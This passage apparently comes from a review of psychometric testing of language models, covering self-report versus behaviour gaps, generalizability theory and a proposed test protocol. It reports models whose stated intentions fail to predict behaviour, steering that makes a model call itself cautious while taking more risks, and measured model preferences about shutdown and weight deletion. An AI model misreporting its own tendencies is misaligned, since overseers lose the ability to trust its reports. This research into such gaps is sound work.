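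But for sycophancy, the link disappeared when the questionnaire was no longer in the context. The models' self-reports stayed fairly similar between the two settings (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour changed completely. Answering questions about a policy seems to have led the models to follow it. If so, the questionnaire influences the behaviour it is supposed to predict, and the correlation of 0.47 can't be used to predict behaviour in conversations without a questionnaire.

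Honesty is the most encouraging case, although Kocielnik and colleagues call this result provisional because they couldn't run one of their checks on it. The implicit bias result is stable, but a model made more stereotyped associations in runs where its stated intention to avoid bias was stronger. They count this as agreeing with theory, because people who try to suppress a bias can show the same reversal, but anyone who took the model's stated intention at face value would still be misled.

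In separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't restore the correlation with behaviour. For honesty, personas reduced it from 0.53 to 0.38.

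Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) later looked for a cause in the models' internal activity. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, they added a direction to the activations of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models answered questionnaires and while they played the card game or a game of inflating a balloon without bursting it. Directions derived from personality descriptions, such as that of someone who seeks thrills, clearly shifted self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but shifted behaviour in none of 40. Directions derived from a model's own choices in a game shifted behaviour in all 16 combinations but changed self-reports very little.

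The researchers also combined the two kinds of direction to make a model describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts. Changing what these models say about their willingness to take risks is therefore a poor way to change how much risk they take.

Even a good questionnaire might not predict how these small models behave, because they may have no general appetite for risk to detect. A direction derived from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. Human risk-taking also varies between areas of life, and a general tendency explains only part of it. Directions built from instructions to take risks did change both self-reports and behaviour, but their effect on behaviour fell to 32% once the researchers removed superficial cues such as a tendency to choose larger quantities. That tendency resembles the response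 bias found in questionnaires, and it can make a model appear to seek risk in any game where bigger numbers mean more risk.

### Items that give away what they measure

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether questionnaire items whose subject is easy to guess, such as "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature", make models look more consistent than they are. They compared the questionnaire scores of eight open models (up to 235 billion parameters) with the replies those models would be likely to give to users.

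They used 104 queries from chatbot conversations and advice columns, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. If people with higher benevolence scores tended to give a reply higher ratings, with a correlation of at least 0.30, the reply counted as expressing benevolence. A model's score for a value is then

score = average of log P(reply | query) over the replies that express the value

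with the replies to each query averaged first, so that every query has the same weight.

On average, a model's ranking of the ten values on the PVQ-40 correlated at 0.74 with its ranking on the 21-item version, but at only 0.31 with the ranking in its replies. For the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the correlations were 0.77 with a ten-item version and 0.26 with the replies. Models differed widely; the PVQ-40 and the replies correlated at 0.72 in Qwen 2.5 72B and at −0.08 in the smaller Qwen 3 model.

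Song and colleagues also found that people's questionnaire scores predict which replies they identify with, in a test on people whose data had not been used to classify the replies. So there was reason to expect some agreement between scores and replies in models too.

Scoring replies by their probability has a weakness, because that probability depends on much more than the values a reply expresses. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.3, a reply of 50 tokens has a log-probability of about −60 and one of 100 tokens about −120. Every model would therefore score low on benevolence if the benevolent replies happened to be longer. Song and colleagues found that the gap remained when they used the average log-probability per token, but averaging doesn't remove the influence of topic and style.

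Changes in the scores are better evidence, because each reply is compared with its own baseline, which cancels out most of these influences. The researchers compared four models before and after instruction tuning, and the values that rose on the PVQ-40 were not the ones that rose in the replies. They also gave models personas, such as a left-wing person or someone over 80. The resulting changes on the PVQ-40 resembled real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey, with an average similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no resemblance. For the replies, the average similarity was −0.03. A researcher who validated simulated people only with a questionnaire would therefore overestimate how realistically they behave.

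The models could easily tell what a questionnaire item measured. When asked whether an item measured a given value or trait, they scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on average, where 1 is perfect, depending on the questionnaire. For the replies to users, they scored 0.09. The researchers then rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and the Big Five Inventory to make what they measured less obvious. For instance, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

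On the Big Five Inventory, the share of variation in answers explained by the trait an item measures fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models. On the PVQ-40, it fell from 53% to 43%, and in only five models, which could be chance (p = 0.078). This was a weak test because the models still recognised most of the rewritten value items. On both questionnaires, agreement with the replies improved on average.

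These results suggest that models infer from obvious wording which answer suits a helpful assistant, much as they give more desirable answers when given many items together. Consistent with this, instruction tuning raised the share of variation explained by the value from 42% to 61% on the original PVQ-40 items, but left it at 45% on the rewritten ones. Another explanation is that some of the new items measure the trait less well. For example, many talkative people would deny that they keep going long after everyone else has run out of things to say. Giving both versions to people would show how much consistency the rewriting removes.

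### Questionnaires written for models

Human traits may be the wrong ones to ask about. Models differ in ways that human personality inventories don't cover, such as how often they refuse harmless requests or add disclaimers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about such tendencies and gave each item to each model 30 times, in a new conversation each time. The answers formed five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each group's internal consistency was excellent by the usual standards, with a coefficient alpha of at least 0.93.

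Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. The correlation between a model's self-report and these ratings averaged 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

The ratings had reliabilities from 0.31 to 0.62, so even a perfect questionnaire could have correlated with them at only about 0.55 to 0.78. But unreliable ratings don't explain the result for guardedness (how cautious a model was). People rated guardedness the most reliably, yet the models' self-reports correlated with their ratings at −0.14.

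Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, or 0.71 after correction for unreliability. Even this correlation is uncertain, because with 25 models the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The models' self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words they wrote (r = 0.12).

Three language models also rated the replies, and their ratings of responsiveness correlated with the self-reports at 0.53, compared with 0.18 for the human ratings. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04, uncorrected for the number of tests). If it is real, a researcher who used only language models as judges would conclude that the questionnaire works. Contreras also wrote some items as short scenarios with four possible actions. These ranked the models in a completely different order from the direct statements about the same tendencies, so part of the disagreement is already present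 within the questionnaire.

In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) matched the questions to the behaviour even more closely. They had models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each and classified how the models worked in 23 respects, such as when they asked the user questions. They then asked 14 of the models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to choose their typical behaviour from the same categories.

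The models' answers matched their most common behaviour in 50.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers matched most often, in 16 of 23 cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5's least often, in 8. The models' behaviour was steady enough to predict, since a profile based on half of the tasks was closest to the same model's profile on the other half about 90% of the time.

Random guessing is also an easy standard to beat. The models behaved fairly similarly, with an average similarity of 0.80 between two profiles on a scale up to 1. Assuming a model behaves like most others might therefore predict its behaviour better than its own answers do.

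### Why the results differ

The studies report very different correlations between self-report and behaviour, but they don't all measure the same relationship. The table shows what varies in each comparison and what a high correlation would mean.

| What varies | Meaning of a high correlation | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | The model plays each character consistently in questionnaires and tasks | Kovač and colleagues |
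| Runs of one model | Runs with a more cautious self-report also have more cautious behaviour | Han and colleagues; Kocielnik and colleagues |
| Values within one model | The model's priorities are the same on a questionnaire and in its replies | Song and colleagues |
| Models | Scores can rank models by their behaviour | Contreras; Zhao and colleagues |

The 0.67 for honesty and Contreras's 0.09 are compatible, because self-report and behaviour could vary together across a model's runs even if a comparison between models showed no link. The human figures of 0.20 and 0.47 come from comparing different people, so their closest equivalent is a comparison between models, where the evidence for a link is weakest.

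A close match between item and task helps, because intentions predicted behaviour within a conversation and the Big Five did not. But it isn't enough. The questions in *AgentHabit* matched the behaviour almost exactly, and the models were still wrong about half the time. Putting the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation can create a link between scores and behaviour that disappears when they are separated, as happened with sycophancy. The kind of task matters too, since the link for honesty mostly remained in separate conversations.

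A model's self-reports can match its behaviour well on one test and poorly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the strongest links between intentions and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations, but it described its own working habits least accurately. Qwen 235B had the most human-like associations in *The Personality Illusion*, with 82% in the expected direction, but its intentions didn't predict its behaviour once the questionnaire was in a separate conversation. A developer who finds that a model's self-reports are accurate for one kind of behaviour would have to test them again for other kinds.

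## What claims a questionnaire score can support

Suppose a chatbot scores +0.8 for benevolence on the PVQ-40. A developer could quote this number as the result of one test, as a description of a product, or as a fact about the model behind the product. If the prompt told the chatbot to answer as someone else, a social scientist could also quote it as an estimate of that person's score. Each claim needs different evidence.

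| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| What the model answers to this prompt | After this text, the model usually picks "like me" | The exact prompt, model version and settings, with enough runs to estimate the probabilities |
| Its tendency in one deployed configuration | Our patient-advice chatbot puts benevolence above power | The product's own system prompt and settings, with a sample of its real conversations |
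| Its average and spread over many contexts | This model values benevolence | A sample from a stated range of contexts, and the spread between them |
| How well it simulates a named persona | The model answers as this patient would | The patient's own answers, which the prompt must not contain |

To show how a model answers one particular prompt, a researcher only has to publish the prompt, the model version and the settings. If the model samples its answers at random, one run isn't enough. When it picks "like me" in a share p of n runs, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.05 for 60 out of 100 runs. These results help a developer notice that an update has changed the model's answers, but readers usually take a published score to describe more than the answers to one prompt.

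A hospital that runs a patient-advice chatbot needs to know how its own product answers. The system prompt and settings stay the same, so mainly the conversations vary. With the patients' permission, the hospital could sample real conversations, stop each at a random point and put the questionnaire item to a copy of the chatbot, so that the question stays out of the patient's own conversation. Asking in an empty chat would show only how the chatbot answers before anyone has written to it. The result would not transfer to another product built on the same model. The models Lu and colleagues tested stayed in the assistant role during coding tasks but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations, so a coding tool and a companion app may need separate tests.

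A simulated person is a different case because there is a right answer to compare with, at least if the person exists. The error of a simulated score has two parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance between equivalent prompts

Suppose a patient's true score is 2.0, and the model's scores average 2.6 over many equivalent prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The squared bias is 0.36 and the variance is 0.09, so the mean squared error is 0.45. Averaging over the prompts removes the variance but not the bias. The simulated eating-disorder patients' scores had this kind of bias, since they agreed closely between runs but were too high.

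Schwager and colleagues suggest comparing a persona's averaged answers with those of people who completed the same questionnaire, but they haven't done so, so the accuracy of their simulations remains unknown. The comparison should also include a simple baseline, such as the majority view, which Haller and colleagues used when predicting politicians' answers. A fictional persona such as Gandalf has no true score, so a researcher can at most compare the model's answers with those that readers of Tolkien would expect.

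### Why repeated runs don't help

The claim that a model values benevolence in general covers contexts that nobody has tried. It is tempting to support it by giving the same questionnaire many times and reporting a small standard error. The score from one run is

X = T + s + e

The score from one run is T + s + e, where T is the model's average over all the contexts the claim covers, s is the shift caused by the context in use, and e is the chance variation of that run. Averaging n runs in the same context divides the variance of e by n but leaves s unchanged, because every run contains the same shift.

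Suppose a model's average security score is 0.5, a chat about chess raises it by 0.4, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. After 100 runs following that chat, the mean will be close to 0.9, with a standard error of 0.03. The 95% interval is about 0.84 to 0.96, which excludes the model's actual average of 0.5. More runs after the same chat would narrow the interval around 0.9 without correcting the error.

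With random sampling switched off, repeated runs should be identical and the standard error zero. Even with sampling on, the runs may hardly differ. *AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the random seed or the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, added little variation to the tested models' answers.

### Treating contexts as a source of error

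Researchers can calculate how many contexts they need using generalizability theory, which Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972) set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. The theory divides measurement error into sources called facets, such as items, occasions or raters, whereas classical test theory puts all error into a single term, E. Shavelson (1991) explains in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* that each classical reliability coefficient defines error somewhat differently, and that generalizability theory lets researchers estimate these different errors at the same time.

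For language models, context can be one facet and the items of a scale another. If every model answers every item in every context, the coefficient for ranking the models is

G = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mc/nc + σ²mi/ni + σ²res/(nc · ni))

where nc is the number of contexts and ni the number of items. The variances have the following meanings:

- σ²m is the variance between models in their averages over all contexts and items.
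- σ²mc is large if contexts affect models differently, for example if chess raises security in one model and lowers it in another.
- σ²mi is large if some models score high on one item of the scale and others on another.
- σ²res is everything else, including the randomness of single runs.

Suppose σ²m = 0.20, σ²mc = 0.30, σ²mi = 0.10 and σ²res = 0.40, and the scale has four items. With one context,

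G = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.025 + 0.10) = 0.32

With ten contexts, the context term shrinks to 0.03 and the residual term to 0.01, so

G = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03 + 0.025 + 0.01) ≈ 0.75

The table compares other ways of spending the effort, on the assumption that all of σ²res is chance variation between runs.

| Contexts | Items | Runs per item and context | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.32 |
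| 1 | 4 | 50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 0.86 |

Fifty runs in one context require 200 answers per model, the same number as one run in each of fifty contexts. Yet they raise the coefficient only from 0.32 to 0.38, less than adding a second context does. Using ten times as many items raises it little more than the repeated runs do, because all the items share the same context.

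G depends on which contexts the researcher wants the result to cover. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, stresses that the investigator decides which conditions belong to the "universe", the full set to which the result should apply. One investigator may accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters of a writing test, while another may define the raters differently. Likewise, a researcher who cares only about everyday chat can leave out C++ files. If σ²mc over everyday topics were 0.05, a single context would give a coefficient of 0.53. A researcher who includes C++ files could correctly report a very different coefficient for the same models, because it would apply to a different universe.

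The coefficient also leaves out any shift that a context causes equally in all models, since such a shift doesn't change their ranking. But the shift matters to a safety assessor who wants to know whether a score exceeds a fixed threshold. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which applies the theory to models that rate patients, therefore reports a second coefficient, Φ, whose error includes the shared shifts. In the example, if the shared shift between contexts had a variance of 0.20, Φ would be 0.24 for one context and 0.70 for ten, leaving out shared differences between items.

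Estimating these variances takes many models as well as many contexts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.251 for five models on four safety benchmarks, each run with four scaffolds (the software around a model that organises its work). The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking of the models could be worthless or quite dependable. Like reliability, the coefficient is of no use for a single model. A researcher with only one model can instead report the mean over contexts and its standard error, which is the standard deviation between contexts divided by √nc.

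### A good average and a single conversation

A coefficient of 0.75 means that we can rank the models' averages fairly well, but not that we can predict what a model will answer after a particular conversation. In the example, a model's scores in new contexts vary around its own average with a standard deviation of √(0.30 + 0.40/4), or about 0.63 points, excluding any shift shared by all the models. The models' averages have a standard deviation of only √0.20, or about 0.45 points.

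If two models' average scores differ by 0.45 points and both are given the same randomly chosen conversation, the model with the lower average will score higher about three times in ten. This assumes that the two models' deviations from their averages are independent and normally distributed. Testing each model in a thousand conversations would make the averages more precise but would not change this proportion.

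An average can also hide a rare but serious exception. A model that scores +1.5 on benevolence in nine contexts and −2.5 in the tenth has a mean of +1.1, the same as a model that scores +1.1 every time. Someone choosing a chatbot for vulnerable users would want to know which of the two they were choosing.

### When the method of asking changes

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied generalizability theory to recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to them, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. The facet of interest was the method of asking. Hung used five:

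- choosing between two outcomes
- predicting that choice
- stating how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
- collecting points until a cost described in numbers becomes too high
- doing the same with a cost described in words

Each of the eight models answered five times through each method, and five of the models gave complete enough answers for the main analysis. The coefficient for differences between models' rankings of the 15 outcomes was 0.348. Doubling the number of repeats would raise it only to 0.378, while doubling the number of methods would raise it to 0.516. Hung's published variances imply that with a single method, the coefficient couldn't exceed about 0.12, even with unlimited repeats.

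How well AI preferences could be measured depended greatly on the topic. Attitudes to human oversight had a coefficient of 0.894, so a different method would probably rank the models much the same way. The coefficient was zero for deletion of the model's weights and for memory between conversations.

These were preference tasks, and the five methods differ from one another more than two conversations held before the same questionnaire, so the figures don't carry over to the PVQ-40. Hung also rescaled each model's scores within each method to the same spread. This is a technical weakness because Gemini answered exactly zero on 96% of the exchange-rate questions, and rescaling magnified whatever small variation was left. But leaving out any one method changed the main result very little, so the rescaling can't fully explain it.

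The coefficient is low partly because the five models have similar preferences. Using the published variances to calculate it for a model's whole ranking, including the part it shares with the others, gives about 0.65. People's distinctive value profiles are also less stable than their overall ones. Both 0.348 and 0.65 are probably too high, because some of the five methods nearly duplicate each other. Choosing and predicting the choice gave almost the same ranking (r = 0.99), as did the two tasks with points (0.86), but the ranking from choosing was unrelated to those from the tasks with points (0.01 and −0.29).

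### The case for the questionnaires

Several groups conclude that human questionnaires work on language models. *MindShift* cites Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues among those who found such tests reliable and valid in large models, and mentions that others doubt whether this extends to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It also cites the same group for a common argument for validity, in which researchers give the model a personality in the prompt and check whether its scores match that personality.

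*MindShift* uses this argument. Each prompt begins with an everyday persona, such as a vegetarian who likes swimming and has a new job in advertising, and then adds one of three descriptions related to a scale of the Minnesota inventory. For depression, the three describe a positive person, a somewhat passive person, and someone with a bleak view of their own prospects and abilities. The scores of large instruction-tuned models nearly always moved in the direction the description implied.

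A model can follow instructions to adopt a persona without having a default trait. Suppose two models both score 2 on anxiety when told to be calm and 4.5 when told to be nervous. Without a persona, one scores about 2.5 after every conversation, while the other scores anywhere from 2 to 4.5 depending on the conversation. Both would pass a test of whether scores change with the assigned persona, but only the first has a stable default.

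*MindShift* can't tell such models apart because it has no condition without a persona. Even its baseline scores come from 100 everyday personas, given to every model with identical instructions. These scores still differed between model families, and instruction-tuned versions mostly differed clearly from their base models, so the differences must come from the models. They could reflect a default trait, a response bias, or a tendency to fill in what the persona leaves out. A score of 50 in this study is the average of a population of language models, so it can't show whether a model is anxious by human standards.

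Models that scored higher on defensiveness also gave longer answers to two sets of reasoning questions, with rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.81. The p-values imply that this comparison included only about eleven models. Instruction tuning may account for these correlations without any underlying trait, because it can change both how a model describes itself and how much it explains.

Persona evidence is much more relevant to a claim about simulated people. A model can't usefully simulate a depressed person if its depression score doesn't rise when the prompt describes one. But a higher score isn't enough, because the model can exaggerate the symptoms, as it did with the simulated patients.

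Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 a questionnaire of thirteen statements about Amazon's product recommendations. It measures how useful people find the recommendations, how easy they find them to use, and whether they intend to keep buying. Each model completed the questionnaire 500 times, and 248 people completed it once each. To make the runs differ without using personas, the researchers filled in a random answer to a randomly chosen item, then asked the rest in random order with all earlier answers visible.

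The researchers supplied a random first answer in each run. Coefficient alpha was between 0.79 and 0.96 in every model except Llama 2, but this procedure can produce a high alpha in a model that has no opinion and merely stays close to the first answer. The models did more than repeat one number. Their answers to items about usefulness correlated more strongly with each other than answers to items about different things, so the answers evidently reflected which statements belong together. But the differences between runs began with the random first answers, so they can't reveal a model's own view of shopping recommendations.

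The models also match people less closely than Li and colleagues suggest. In people, the intention to buy depended mostly on ease of use, with a coefficient of 0.65 against 0.22 for usefulness. In all four models, usefulness mattered more (0.46 against 0.30 in GPT-4o). Li and colleagues count this as agreement because all the coefficients are positive.

### What persists across languages

The strongest evidence for a default comes from studies that assign no persona and vary something else. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. Each model took every questionnaire five times in Chinese and five times in English, with each item in a fresh context.

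The models shared a broad pattern of high scores for fairness and agreeableness and low scores for dominance and harmful impulses, but they differed enough for a computer program to tell them apart. Trained on four of the five runs, the program identified the model behind the remaining run from its answers in 81% to 83% of cases, compared with 11% for random guessing. When trained on one language and tested on the other, it was still correct in up to 78% of cases, though its inputs in this test could include which items a model had left unanswered.

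All nine models received the same instructions, so following them can't explain this result. A uniform preference for high numbers also can't explain why most models scored high on fairness and low on dominance. Response bias could still be part of what makes each model recognisable, since a model that tends to answer 4 will probably do so in both languages. The researchers could check this by removing each model's bias from its scores before training the program.

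Unanswered items also complicate the scores. After up to five attempts, 13% of items still had no usable answer (38% for DeepSeek-V3.2). When a later attempt succeeded, the researchers recorded that answer, so the profile of a model that at first declined to answer or replied in an invalid format partly describes how it answers when asked repeatedly.

A second version of the instructions changed GPT-5.4's scores only slightly but changed some other models' scores more. The researchers used the second version about ten weeks after the first, so updates to the models may have contributed to these changes. None of the models had a conversation before answering the items, so the study supports claims about these questionnaires in two languages much more strongly than claims about what the same models would answer in the middle of a long chat. Shao and colleagues call for broader tests of whether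 the profiles predict behaviour.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) used a wider range of languages, putting 63 items from two international value surveys to ten models in eleven languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular country's perspective. Both the language and the instruction changed the answers, but the models still gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. Whatever the models' origin, their answers remained closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

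The progressive answers are better evidence of a default than the neutral ones. A model that ignored the content or spread its choices evenly over the scale would also appear neutral, but neither behavior would explain a departure from the middle on social tolerance in particular. So part of a value profile does persist across languages, which supports a claim such as "these models tend to express socially tolerant views". It doesn't support ranking one model above another, because the ten models were so similar.

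The same persistence makes the models less suitable for simulating people from other countries. Telling the models to take a country's perspective moved their answers towards that country's values more than asking in the country's language did, and doing both worked no better than giving the instruction in English. But the answers moved only part of the way. A strong default makes a simulated population less varied than the real one, although it also makes a general description of the model more dependable.

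### A protocol for one model

No published study has combined all the precautions that these results show are needed, but none of these precautions is difficult. The following plan would test whether a current model has a stable value profile on the PVQ-40. The numbers are suggestions for a model with moderate context effects.

1. Write down the claim and the range of contexts before collecting any answers. A claim about everyday chat needs everyday chats, and a claim about all uses also needs code, long documents and emotional conversations. Record the exact model version, system prompt and settings.

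2. Draw 40 contexts at random from that range, with at least two different texts for each topic. With only one joke, nobody can tell whether jokes in general matter or just that transcript. Include an empty context, but don't treat it as the model's true state.

3. Balance the keying. The PVQ-40 has no reverse-keyed items, so the researcher would have to write some, such as a portrait of someone content to live on very little as the reverse of wanting to be rich. People should answer these new items first, to check that they measure the same value. Reversing the direction of the scale on half the items, as Meyer and colleagues suggest, would be a cheaper but still untested addition.

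4. Ask every item twice in each context, with the options in a new random order each time. The agreement between the two profiles from the same context provides the baseline that Kovač and colleagues' 2024 study lacked. If profiles from the same context agree no better than profiles from different contexts, the contexts aren't the cause of the instability.

5. Use fresh contexts for the main score, then give the whole questionnaire once in sequence after each of the same 40 contexts, with the items in random order. If the items agree much more closely in sequence, the model is probably inferring or copying from its earlier answers. Changing one earlier answer in a few of the runs would help to show which.

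6. Report the spread beside the mean. For each value, this means the standard deviation between contexts and the lowest and highest scores, along with the share of contexts in which the order of priorities holds. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the mean over 40 contexts has a 95% interval of about ±0.19. Rare exceptions are harder to exclude. Even if benevolence ranks above power in all 40 contexts, the order could still be reversed in up to 7% of the range.

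7. Check the score against behaviour in separate conversations that don't contain the questionnaire. The tasks should resemble the intended use, and there should be enough of them to average out the peculiarities of any single one. People should rate at least some of the replies, since language models may judge them differently. If the scores don't predict the ratings, the researcher can still describe how the model fills in the questionnaire, but shouldn't use the scores to choose a model for its behaviour.

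The questionnaire part takes 3,200 answers in fresh contexts and 1,600 in sequence. In their 2023 study, Kovač and colleagues used 10,000 answers for five conversation topics because they repeated each topic with 50 orders of the options. The same number of answers would have covered 250 different conversations with one order each.
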